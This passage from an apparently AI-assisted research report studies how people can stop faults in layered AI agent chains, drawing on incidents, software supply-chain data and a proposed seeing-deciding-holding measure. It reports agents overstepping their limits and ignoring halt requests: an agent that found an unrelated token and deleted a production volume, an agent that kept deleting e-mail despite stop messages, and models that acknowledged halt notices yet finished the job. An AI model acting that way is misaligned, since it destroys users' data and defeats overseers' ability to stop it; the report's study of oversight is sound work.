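| Commit point | Each trade | Deleting the environment | Each deletion, or up to 30 days later | When the last backup disappears |
| Seeing | Staff had unread e-mails and an incomplete monitor | Unclear | User could read the commands in the chat | Founder was watching but had no warning |
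| Refusing | Checks only above the faulty router | Engineer's access bypassed the usual approval | Only a written instruction, which the summary dropped | Only written rules; Railway's API had no check |
| Stopping | No procedure for disconnecting the router | No reported attempt | Messages failed; killing the processes worked | No time |
| Undoing | Rollback made things worse | Apparently by rebuilding | Possibly from the trash folder | Only Railway could do it |
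| Time | 45 minutes of trading | 13 hours, or "brief" according to Amazon | At least three minutes of ignored messages | Nine seconds to delete, about two days to recover |

The incidents differ in whether the harm came from many small actions or one large one. The harm to Knight and Yue built up one trade or e-mail at a time, so even a late stop would have prevented the rest. If Knight's trades came at a steady pace, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have prevented almost 90% of them. At AWS and PocketOS, a single deletion did the damage, and a stop command after it could not help. People had to refuse the deletion beforehand or undo it afterwards.

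### What another layer would have made worse

Another layer would probably have hurt Yue most. If she had given the job to an orchestrator that passed it to a subagent, her instruction could have been lost in the extra handover. The chat might have shown only that the orchestrator was tidying her inbox, in which case she would have noticed the deletions later. Her messages would also have reached the orchestrator first, while the subagent kept deleting. Killing every process would still have worked if both agents ran on the Mac mini, but not if the subagent ran on another company's computers.

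Another agent in the chain at PocketOS would have made little difference to whether someone could stop the command, because nobody can read, understand and halt a command in nine seconds, however few layers there are. A longer chain might have made the cause harder to find afterwards, but in this case Crane could see the request that did the damage. Too little is public about the Kiro outage to judge how a longer chain would have affected it.

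Of these incidents, Knight's loss comes closest to being caused by layering. One part of its order system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS, which kept sending child orders. The checks were also misplaced, in layers above the one where the fault arose. Guardrails that run only at the two ends of an agent chain have the same weakness. Still, the disaster also required several other mistakes, including dead code on a live server and a botched installation.

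The other three incidents each involved a single agent with a person directly above it and an outside service directly below, so they aren't evidence that a fourth or fifth layer makes intervention harder. Broad permissions, fast actions and the lack of ways to undo them explain most of the harm. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume did so without a long delegation chain.

But the agents' own behavior also contributed. A person with mismatched credentials would probably not search unrelated files for a token and then delete a volume in the hope of fixing the problem. Abdelwahab argues that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift. He also thinks that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, where a person would tend to stop and ask for help. If he is right, the first layer of AI is risky even without a second, although his company has an interest in blaming the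 agent.

A grid like this also covers only the layers people know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an internal evaluation divided work among themselves in a way nobody had designed.

### What another check would have prevented

Each incident had at least one plausible check that could have prevented most of the damage.

At Knight, a second technician could have found the missed server before trading began. Failing that, a program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have detected the excess orders, even if it wasn't designed to check for Power Peg. A working $2 million limit could also have detected the problem. One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns when certain strategies broke their profit-and-loss limits, so the company had the technology to stop trading automatically.

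The obvious check in the Kiro incident is the second approver, who would have had to understand that the change deleted a live environment. A tired reviewer might have approved it anyway. Narrower permissions would have been more dependable because they don't rely on anyone's attention.

Yue could have given OpenClaw permission to read her e-mail but not to delete it. The harness could also have held every deletion until she approved it. Neither safeguard depends on what the agent remembers.

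PocketOS needed only a token limited to managing domains. A confirmation step might have helped too, but an agent can type a volume's name as easily as a person can. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message.

The 48-hour grace period is even less demanding, because nobody has to judge the request in advance. Somebody only has to notice the loss within two days, and Crane noticed within minutes. The delay is a drawback for customers who want their data deleted immediately, and it wouldn't help with a payment or an e-mail to an outsider.

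Some of these checks would add a layer and give people a better chance of catching a fault. Amazon's peer reviewer is one more person between the request and the action, and a program that compares orders is one more system between the router and the exchange. By contrast, Knight's three upstream systems and PocketOS's two sets of written rules added little protection, because the harmful action didn't have to pass any of them to take effect.

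### Incidents that never become news

All four incidents became public because something went wrong. When a second reviewer rejects one of Kiro's changes, or a Railway customer restores a volume from the dashboard, there is usually nothing to report. Yue's trouble-free weeks with the test inbox are public only because of the incident that followed. These incidents are therefore almost no evidence of how often people intervene successfully.

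Failures can also stay out of public view. AWS wrote an internal report on the Kiro outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the public knows of it because employees talked to a newspaper. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database's disk after the user asked it to analyze a connection error. The post got no replies. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds all destructive changes for the user to review. The user may have approved the change without understanding it, or the review may not have worked as described.

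An incident is more likely to reach the news if the victim has an audience. Yue's job made her story ironic as well as alarming, and Crane's post spread widely. The sources also have interests to protect. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway sells hosting, and Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account. The SEC's findings are the most detailed of the four accounts, but they come from a settlement.

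The selection also makes it hard to compare short chains with long ones. Suppose companies run 10,000 short chains and 1,000 long ones, and 30 of the short chains and 10 of the long ones fail badly enough to make the news. Three-quarters of the published failures would then involve short chains, even though the long ones failed more than three times as often (1% against 0.3%). So the short chains at AWS, Meta and PocketOS don't show that depth is harmless. To find out, researchers would need to know how many chains of each length were running and how many faults people caught in time.

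## What software supply chains show about intervening at a distance

Software packages provide better evidence of how depth affects intervention than news reports, which mostly cover failures. A package is ready-made code that other programs use, and public registries record which packages depend on which. Researchers can therefore study both long and short chains of dependencies, including chains that people repaired without incident.

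Suppose the small program that holds the shop's Stripe key uses a payments package. The payments package uses a package for sending web requests, which uses a package for keeping logs. The logging package is a transitive dependency of the shop's program, meaning that the program uses it only through other packages. The shop's developer chose the payments package but not the logging package, and may never have heard of it, but it still runs inside the program that holds the Stripe key.

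### How far down the Log4j flaw lay

In December 2021, developers learned that Log4j, a popular logging package for the Java language, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main registry of Java packages, and found 35,863 packages that depended on Log4j. Only about 7,000 used it directly. In more than 80% of the packages, the flaw was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies, most often five levels and in some cases nine.

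Google later reduced the total to just over 17,000, about 4% of the registry, because the first count included a Log4j component that turned out to be safe. The depth figures come from the larger count, so they are only a rough guide.

Google argued that a deeper flaw takes longer to repair because more packages have to change, but it didn't measure repair by depth. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) measured it and found that maintainers who used Log4j directly fixed their packages fastest, and that repair slowed as the distance from Log4j grew. The share of packages whose latest version still had the flaw took 308 days to fall to half. Of the flawed versions that maintainers released after the disclosure, 94% had inherited the flaw through another package. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the affected packages used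 Log4j indirectly to begin with.

Some of the delay may have been reasonable. A package far from Log4j in the dependency chain is less likely to run the flawed code, so its maintainers had less reason to hurry. They were also less likely to know about the problem. Still, attackers kept exploiting the flaw until 2025, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

Java packages are more likely to inherit a known flaw than to have one of their own. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4 million package releases. Only 1% had a known flaw of their own, but 46.8% had one in their direct or indirect dependencies.

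### One fix on its way up

Suppose the flaw is in the shop's logging package, three levels below its program. Each package specifies the exact version it needs of the next one, as about 99% of Java dependencies do. The fix then has to move up one package at a time:

1. The maintainers of the logging package release a fixed version.
2. The maintainers of the web-request package switch to that version, test their code and release a new version of their own.
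3. The maintainers of the payments package do the same with the new web-request package.
4. The shop's developer installs the new payments package.

Until step 2 is complete, the payments maintainers have no repaired web-request package to switch to, so one maintainer on vacation can hold up everyone further up the chain. According to *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), maintainers took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix for a package they used directly. Three such steps in a row would take about 15 months. This estimate is rough because it adds medians, and people respond faster to a famous flaw, but delays that seem tolerable at one level can add up to a serious delay over several.

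Releasing the fix early doesn't solve this. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed 832 flaws in Java packages. In about 82% of cases, a fixed version was available before the flaw appeared in the US government's public database, so users could have updated before most attackers knew about it. But 85% of the 1,677 updates that the team could date came after the disclosure. Developers also seem to have installed many fixes without knowing it, since only 7% of the sampled discussions attached to these updates mentioned the flaw.

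The maintainers directly above a flaw have the most influence. In *Mitigating Persistence*, they held up the fix on 35% of the dependency paths examined, almost as many as all the intermediate maintainers further up combined (37%). *Mitigating Persistence* also simulated letting packages accept any compatible newer version instead of an exact one. Making this change only in packages that used Log4j directly would have cut the number of flawed versions by 46%, and making it at ten levels would have cut the number by 90%.

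The shop's developer doesn't have to wait for any of these people. Java's build tools let a program override the version of any package below it, so the developer can require the fixed logging package. The risk is that the packages in between won't work with it. An override also repairs only the shop's own program, and everyone else who uses the payments package still gets the flawed version. Overriding a version correctly takes expertise, too. Of the roughly 296,000 project files that overrode the version of a package with known flaws, only 14% avoided all of those flaws.

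Similarly, if the manager corrected the refund subagent directly, she would fix the current job, but the orchestrator could give the next subagent the same faulty instruction.

### Removing a package at the bottom

By removing a package, a registry can simultaneously affect every program that depends on it. The best-known removal is one that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, didn't want. In March 2016, npm sided with the messaging company Kik in a dispute over a package name, and Azer Koçulu, the developer who had been using the name, withdrew 273 packages in response. One was left-pad, a tiny utility that adds characters to the start of a piece of text.

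Thousands of projects depended on left-pad, many of them indirectly, and npm recorded hundreds of failures per minute. Another developer published an identical replacement within ten minutes, but as version 1.0.0. Several dependency chains reached left-pad through a package that accepted only version 0.0.3, so they kept failing. npm restored the original from a backup two and a half hours after the failures began.

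Removing a package affects software any number of layers away without any action from the people in between, so they have no chance to lessen the effect. According to BTW Media, npm changed its rules after the incident so that developers could withdraw a package on their own only within 24 hours of publishing it, and that window is now generally 72 hours.

Registries still remove malware, but they take care not to block legitimate packages. GitHub, which owns npm, scans every new package version and has a person confirm each finding before acting on it. With more than 30,000 packages published a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would block about 300 legitimate ones a day without this check. Each wrongful block could break software that depends on the package, as the removal of left-pad did. The human check prevents this, but it gives real malware more time to spread.

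### Pinning, updating and waiting

Developers can protect their own programs by pinning each dependency to an exact version. Pinning keeps out malicious new releases, but it also keeps out security fixes, so experts give advice that seems contradictory. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that 232,836 of about 1.08 million npm packages depended on at least one package with a known flaw, and it recommends accepting new minor versions automatically instead of pinning. But *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) points out that automatic acceptance also lets a malicious release spread quickly.

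A compromise is to accept new versions only after a delay, often called a cooldown. Suppose the registry removes a malicious release within three hours of its publication:

| The shop's setting | Malicious release | Security fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Stays out | Waits until someone changes the version |
| Always the newest version | Gets in if the shop installs during those three hours | Arrives with the next installation |
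| Newest version after three days | Stays out | Arrives three days late |
| The same, with security fixes exempt | Stays out | Arrives with the next installation |

The last setting is clearly the best of the four, and it has become more common. Dependabot is a GitHub tool that proposes updates to developers. Since July 2026 it has waited three days before proposing an ordinary new version, while still proposing security fixes immediately, according to GitHub.

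Automatic proposals seem to get fixes adopted much sooner. Hasan and colleagues found that projects with Dependabot's regular updates switched on adopted fixed versions after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Developers who switch it on may also be more careful in other ways, so the tool probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Only 8.5% of the updates came from projects that had it switched on at the time.

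A cooldown is useful only if someone discovers the malware before it ends, which is likely for popular packages but not for obscure ones. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight little-used malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. A three-day delay would have done almost nothing against them. Cooldowns also have a free-rider problem, because if everyone waits, fewer users will come across the malware during the delay. This is less of a worry because registries and security researchers scan new releases without waiting.

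A staged rollout deals with the problem differently, by giving a new version to a few users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. The shop could let a new refund agent handle ten complaints before it gets all 200. (npm's "staged publishing", which GitHub introduced in May 2026, is really an approval gate. A new version waits until a maintainer confirms it with a second proof of identity.)

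### Ingredient lists

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists every package in a program, including the transitive ones. With one, the shop's developer could have searched for Log4j on the day of the disclosure.

These lists can be incomplete. JFrog's *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* warned that checking declared dependencies doesn't find every copy of Log4j. For example, a developer can copy code straight into a package without declaring it.

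People can also know about a flaw and still not fix it. The Log4j flaw was among the most publicized in software, but 15 months after its disclosure, 392 of the 973 popular Java projects on GitHub that used the affected component still had a vulnerable version, according to *Mitigating Persistence*. An SBOM helps people find flaws, but they still need one of the other methods to act on what they find.

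### Response times in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on software supply chains let us measure how long people take to intervene. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes later and blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute.

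Based on LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of them were fetching the newest version. The others had protected themselves without knowing that an attack was coming. The block did not help those who had installed the malware, and they had to replace their own passwords and keys.

Callum McMahon, an outside user, confirmed the malware with help from Claude and reported it to PyPI (Willison, 2026). A similar attack on another package, telnyx, suggests that noticing and judging the problem take most of the time. PyPI's software blocked telnyx automatically based on reports from trusted users, but the whole process took 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than for LiteLLM.

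Speed matters even more when malware spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud, which infected npm packages in September 2025, used its victims' accounts to infect more packages. Maintainers could clean up only their own packages, while the registry could act on all of them. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that matched the malware.

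In August 2026, a successor called ChainDrop infected 444 packages in under four hours, producing 2,212 malicious versions (Likhith, 2026, *ChainDrop npm Worm*). That is more than nine versions a minute, too many for a person to review individually. The malicious versions also had valid provenance, a signed record of where a package comes from (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). The record was accurate because the attackers had used the projects' real publishing process. Similarly, a signed delegation record could prove that a refund request came from the shop's orchestrator, but not that the refund was right.

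The slowest response came in a case involving connected services instead of packages. Many businesses had connected Drift, Salesloft's website chatbot, to the customer records they keep with Salesforce. Attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and used them to steal customer data from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025 (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, 12 days after the data thefts began and two days after the last one with a known date.

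Even then, some Drift tokens had not been revoked. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a few Google accounts on August 9. It revoked those tokens and switched off the connection.

Each customer could have disconnected Drift at any time, but few had a reason to. On August 20, Salesloft asked customers to renew their connections but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned the public six days later. The theft affected as many as 700 customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

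The gap between hours for LiteLLM and days for Drift is probably due largely to who could inspect the compromised software. Anyone can download and inspect a public package, so a stranger could report the problem. Drift's customers couldn't inspect Salesloft's systems, and the stolen tokens made the thefts look like requests from an application they had approved. A shop that uses a vendor's refund agent would be in much the same position as Drift's customers.

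### How far agent chains resemble packages

The 308-day delay for Log4j does not predict the delay for AI agents, because most of it arose when thousands of independent maintainers had to act in sequence, each on their own schedule. The shop's orchestrator and subagents have one owner and may exist for only an hour. If an instruction is wrong, the manager can cancel the run, correct the instruction and start again, without leaving old copies of the refund subagent in use for years.

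But agents' actions also take effect much sooner. A flaw in a package may do no harm for months, so a registry that responds in two and a half hours can prevent most of the damage. A subagent that issues a refund every ten seconds would get through all 200 complaints in 33 minutes.

Packages are also easier to list than the subagents and tools an agent uses. Every copy of a given version contains the same code, so one person who finds a fault can warn all its users. An agent picks its subagents and tools while it works, and its choices may change from one run to the next. A list made beforehand can include everything the agent is allowed to use, but it can't show which of those the agent will pick. If the agent makes a bad decision, there may be no faulty version to withdraw.

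Even the fixed parts of an agent are currently hard to list. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.43 million skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills can rely on other skills, packages and outside services, but there is no standard way to declare these dependencies, and they often appear only in ordinary prose. Almost 59% of the skills share their name with another skill. More than 70% of the packages that skills depended on came in through other skills, so someone reading only the first skill would miss them.

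Ordinary SBOM tools don't recognize these relationships. The team's tool recovered them accurately in tests, which suggests that the problem is mostly a lack of conventions. But the tool only lists what a skill depends on, not what an agent did with the skill.

Despite these differences, the advantage of intervening directly seems to carry over. Interventions that needed every layer to act in turn took longer the more layers there were, while overriding a version, blocking a package and revoking a token worked without the cooperation of the layers in between. That supports sending a stop command straight to the gate in front of the payment service instead of passing it from agent to agent. But a block at the bottom also halts legitimate work, as left-pad showed, so the shop should know how to restart its refunds before it needs to stop them.

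The shop can also copy the idea of treating urgent and routine changes differently. It could delay a vendor's new refund agent for a few days, or try it on a few complaints, but let any withdrawal of permission take effect immediately. Someone could label a harmful update an urgent fix, but rushing a change that only removes permissions is much less dangerous.

Finally, Jia and colleagues recommend that developers keep records similar to lock files, which list the exact version and source of everything a program uses. For agents, the harness would have to write part of this record during the run, noting each subagent it started and the model, skills and tools each one used. If a refund skill later turned out to be faulty, the shop could look up the affected refunds instead of rechecking all of them.

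## Measuring the capacity to intervene at each layer

Agent chains have no equivalent of the public package registries, and they seem to have no standard measure of how well people can intervene. Incident studies, framework tests and benchmarks supply parts of such a measure. The new measure below combines those parts, but nobody has tried it on a working system.

### Three probabilities and a deadline

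Halting a fault before its commit point takes three things:

- Seeing: the fault is visible to someone with the authority to stop the work.
- Deciding: that person recognizes the fault and decides to stop it while there is still time.
- Holding: the stop takes effect at the layer where the fault arose, before the commit point.

An automatic check can take the person's place in any of these. For a fault arising at layer *k*, intervention capacity is the product

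C*ₖ* = S*ₖ* × D*ₖ* × H*ₖ*.

Here S is the share of faults that are visible, D is the share of visible faults that someone decides to stop in time, and H is the share of those decisions that hold.

Deciding to intervene in time and making the intervention hold need separate figures because they fail for different reasons. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. It separates "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the users in the two groups could have done different things. At PocketOS, Crane had no time to decide whether to intervene. Yue decided within minutes, but her stop messages didn't hold.

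All three steps share one deadline:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to arrive < time to commit.

Timing starts when the fault arises, which may be well before anything looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom, with a range of two to eight. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. If each step took ten seconds in the shop, about 50 seconds would pass before the manager had anything to notice. The figure comes only from failed runs, so it leaves out errors that an agent corrected along the way.

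Average times can hide missed deadlines. Suppose the manager usually stops a fault in one minute, but one time in ten she is with a customer and takes 31 minutes. Her average is four minutes. If the commit point comes after five minutes, her average is within the limit, but she stops 10% of faults too late.

The shop also has to decide what counts as one fault. If the refund subagent works through 20 late parcels at one every ten seconds, and the manager needs 60 seconds to notice, 30 to decide and 10 for the stop to arrive, about ten refunds will have gone out by then. If none of them can be canceled, she has saved half the money. She succeeded half the time if the shop counts each refund as a fault, but she failed if it counts the whole job as one, because the job did damage before she stopped it. Counting by refund makes more sense here, but a single deletion like the one at PocketOS can't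 be split into smaller faults.

### The complaints backlog with invented numbers

The figures in this table are made up to show how the calculation works.

| Layer where the fault arises | Example | Seeing | Deciding | Holding | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Leaves the 100-dollar cap out of the subagent's task | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Refund subagent | Treats late parcels as damaged | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
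| Payment tool | Repeats a partial refund after a timeout | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The manager can usually catch a mistake in the orchestrator's plan because the plan appears on her screen before any money moves. A subagent's mistake is harder to see, and refunds go out while she thinks about it. A duplicate payment shows up only in Stripe's records, and her cancel button may not reach a request already running on a separate thread.

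Capacity falls with depth in this table only because of the numbers chosen. A shop with a reliable gate in front of Stripe could have its highest capacity at the bottom of the chain.

The shop could try to improve the payment tool's score for capacity to intervene by raising one of its three figures to 0.9. The score would be 0.16 if the shop raised the figure for seeing, 0.11 for holding and 0.22 for deciding. Raising deciding helps most because it starts lowest and the score is proportional to each figure. In practice, improving deciding might mean delaying any second refund on the same order by ten minutes.

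Perfect decisions would raise the capacity only to 0.24, because the manager would still not see 60% of the faults. A change that affects several factors raises it far more. If the gate held each repeat refund and showed it to her next to the earlier one, the figures might become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.99, for a capacity of 0.71. The 0.8 depends on her reading these requests, which becomes less likely if the gate sends her too many.

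The layer with the lowest capacity isn't always the best place to start, because more faults may arise in another layer. Suppose that out of 100 faults, 20 arise in the orchestrator, 50 in the subagent and 30 in the payment tool. The shop would miss about 5, 34 and 28 of them. It would miss the most in the subagent, even though its capacity to intervene there is more than four times its capacity at the payment tool.

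Missed faults also differ in how far they spread. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test that plants faults in chains of agent steps, a fault's average "cascade radius" grew from 0.9 to 4.7 as the chain grew from three steps to seven. Some of that growth follows from the design of the test. Still, if the orchestrator loses a refund cap, the error can affect every refund in the job, while a duplicate payment affects only one refund.

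The calculation so far assumes that only one person or check could stop each fault. If several could stop the same fault, the shop shouldn't combine their chances of stopping it as if their misses were independent.

### Keeping repairs in a separate column

People can sometimes repair a fault after its commit point, for example by restoring a backup or charging a customer again. Counting these repairs as part of the capacity to intervene would hide the difference between repairing a fault and stopping it. PocketOS got its data back, but only after about two days of disruption.

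A separate entry for each action could state how much of the harm can be repaired, who has to repair it and how long that takes. For a wrong refund, the entry might be "most of the money, if the customer agrees, within two weeks". For an e-mail that reveals one customer's address to another, it would be "none". The shop should then require a high capacity to intervene for such e-mails and could accept a lower one for changes to its own records, which it can restore.

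### Estimating seeing

Trace coverage is the share of actions that someone can follow back to the person's instruction. To measure it, the shop could pick 50 refunds from Stripe's list and try to trace each one through the subagent and the orchestrator to the manager. Starting from Stripe's list matters because a sample of the agents' own logs would miss any refund they never recorded.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* calls the fault this test looks for "lineage discontinuity". It occurs when nobody can unambiguously link an action to the original grant of authority, the delegations in between and the record of how the action ended. For example, if the subagent handles two complaints about the same order, a log entry that gives only the order number could refer to either complaint.

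Trace coverage is only an upper limit on what the manager sees, because traces can go unread. Knight Capital's 97 unread e-mails would have counted as coverage. Alerts that respond only to errors also miss many failures. *Agent Mesh* (2026) reports that delegated work mostly failed through a series of actions that succeeded individually but stopped making progress. In one case, an agent made 54 successful calls in a loop, which ended only because a person noticed. The shop should therefore count a fault as visible only if it appears somewhere the manager looks during the job.

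### Estimating deciding

In a timed drill, the shop plants a harmless fault and records how long people take to respond. The fault could be a refund request for a fictional order, with the gate set never to release the refund. The harness would log when the fault arose, when the manager first opened it, when she decided and when the stop arrived. She should know that drills happen but not when.

The choice of faults can change the result completely. The agent in *OrchestraBench* recovered from every failed tool call by working out the value itself. It recovered from 30% of the ambiguous instructions and from none of the three subtler kinds of fault. Retrying didn't repair the subtler faults and only delayed their detection.

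*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) offers a template for planting technical faults. Each component in its delegated missions had a 15% chance of one fault: stopping altogether, answering 30 seconds late, returning corrupted content or staying silent for 150 seconds. Except when a component stopped altogether, the calling agent received the fault as an ordinary error, and a retry corrected it. Similar drills would help test the shop's software, but a late parcel coded as damaged produces no error, so the shop should plant such miscoded cases too.

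It should also use faults that nobody would dispute, such as a 140-dollar refund under a 100-dollar cap. Trained annotators can disagree badly about when an agent needs interrupting, so a borderline case would test the manager's personal threshold for stepping in more than her attention.

Drills need to include ordinary requests, both to count how often the manager stops good work and to catch scoring mistakes. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, at first counted an agent as having acknowledged a stop notice if its reply contained the word "recuse". The test account was called "recuse-demo", so a reply could match just by listing the account's processes. Munirathinam noticed the problem when an agent that had received no notice was scored as having acknowledged one.

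### Estimating holding

The same experiments show why the shop should judge a stop by what the agent does, not by what it says. Munirathinam had agents check a server's disk space, memory and load, and after the first or second command sent them a notice to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. They mentioned the notice in all 20 trials where it arrived in the conversation but finished the job anyway, and they never mentioned it when it arrived in the output of a command.

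Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same setup. These are all older models, and newer ones may respond better. In another test, a harness that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared succeeded in all 120 trials across six models, compared with 23% when the agents only received a request. A shop that relies on agents to obey a stop message would therefore have to repeat the measurement for every model it uses, while a stop in the harness depends much less on the model.

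Framework probes like Khan's can estimate how often actions still happen after a pause or cancellation. The shop would replace its payment function with one that only writes to a log, press stop and look for later entries. Joshi recommends pressing stop in each phase: before a request goes to the model, during its reply, while an approval is pending, while a tool is running and during the wait before a retry. Joshi also advises ordering events by sequence number, because an event in the same millisecond as the stop can look as if it came afterward when it didn't.

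A log should also record why an action didn't happen. *Agent Mesh* distinguishes actions the system suppressed as duplicates from those it refused because the work had stalled. If the shop's gate blocks a test refund as a duplicate, the test doesn't show whether the stop button works.

Revocation needs its own test. The shop could withdraw the orchestrator's token while every agent below it makes a harmless call each second, then record the time of each agent's last successful call. Some of these withdrawals should come just before an irreversible step. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes "temporal-validity failure" in its list of faults, meaning that an agent loses or misapplies the time at which a revocation or approval takes effect.

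Finally, someone has to search for work still running after the stop. In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's harness, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted. The shop could search again after a minute and after an hour. It could also check scheduled tasks, since a reminder e-mail set for tomorrow won't appear in a list of running programs.

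### How many drills are enough

If stops failed 10% of the time, the shop would still see 30 drills in a row without a failure about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). At the usual 95% confidence level, *n* drills without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate they can't rule out | Time needed at one drill per working day |
|---|---|---|
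| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 weeks |

These figures cover one layer and one kind of fault, and they hold only if nothing changes over 60 weeks, which is unlikely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company has set up the agent as well as on the model, so results may no longer apply after the settings change.

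At five minutes each, 300 drills would take the manager 25 hours, while thousands of software tests can run overnight. The shop can therefore measure holding far more precisely than deciding. Joshi suggests repeating the stop tests most prone to timing problems thirty times. One stop test of Joshi's harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. A single run would miss a fault that rare 90% of the time.

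Ordinary use also provides some data. Joshi's logs of one person's work over about three weeks include 40 turns that the person stopped. Without any drills, the harness could collect evidence on whether stops hold by checking after every real stop whether anything is still running.

A complete drill, from planted fault to confirmed stop, estimates the whole product directly but provides little data on the later steps. With the invented figures for the payment tool, the manager could see 12 of the faults in 30 drills. She would decide in time on about four of them, and two of those stops would hold. Four cases are too few to estimate how often a stop holds. A sensible plan is to run complete drills for the overall figure and separate software tests to find the weak part.

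### When multiplying goes wrong

The formula doesn't require the three factors to be independent, as long as D covers only visible faults and H only the faults that someone decided to stop in time. But the product can be wrong if the shop measures each factor on a different set of faults and multiplies the averages.

Suppose half of the faults are obvious and half are subtle. An obvious fault has a 90% chance of being visible and a 90% chance of a timely decision. For a subtle fault, both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 50% across all faults, and multiplying the two averages gives an estimate that the manager catches 25% of faults in time. The manager actually catches 41%, almost all of them obvious.

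Multiplying the averages can also overestimate how many faults the manager stops. If the faults that are easiest to see are also the fastest to commit, half of all faults might have a 90% chance of being seen and a 10% chance of being stopped in time once seen, with the reverse for the other half. Multiplying the averages still gives 25%, but the manager stops only 9%. Scoring each kind of fault separately avoids most of this problem but requires more drills.

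### What existing instruments measure

The closest published relative of this measure is a set of formulas by Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*. Azevedo distinguishes an agent's raw quality, the share of its work that is right before anyone corrects it, from the corrected quality that the system delivers. If a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors, then

corrected quality = raw quality + (1 − raw quality) × *c*.

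The masking index is the ratio of corrected to raw quality. Say the refund subagent gets 80% of refunds right and the orchestrator corrects 70% of its errors. The manager sees 94% correct refunds, for a masking index of about 1.18. If the subagent then gets worse and only 70% of its refunds are right, she still sees 91%. She sees only a three-point drop when the subagent's accuracy has fallen by ten points, and she might give it more freedom when it needs less. Azevedo proposes logging results both before and after correction at every boundary between agents.

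Azevedo also calculates how much work a reviewer has to check to reach a quality target:

share to review = (target − raw quality) / ((1 − raw quality) × *c*).

If the subagent handles 90% of refunds correctly and the manager catches 80% of the errors in those she reviews, she has to review 62.5% of refunds to reach the target of 95% accuracy. At two minutes each, she can review only 30 of the 60 requests that arrive each hour, which brings accuracy to 94%.

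Azevedo's catch rate roughly combines seeing and deciding, but the formulas leave out deadlines within a single task and the chance that a stop fails to hold. Azevedo's "autonomy time" estimates how long a system can run before gradual decline takes its quality below the target, not the seconds between a wrong refund and its commit point. The evidence comes from one reconstructed workflow and from simulations built on the same assumptions as the formulas. One of these assumptions is that a reviewer's catch rate stays constant, but people's catch rates change over a long session.

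Azevedo acknowledges that a company can usually record corrected quality but needs a sample from before correction to measure raw quality. The company can only infer the catch rate from reviewed errors, so a reviewer who gradually becomes careless may distort the figure.

Interruption benchmarks measure how well agents respond when a user intervenes. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 web tasks, such as finding directions or managing an online shop. They interrupted each task, by default 60% of the way through, to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. When a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30.

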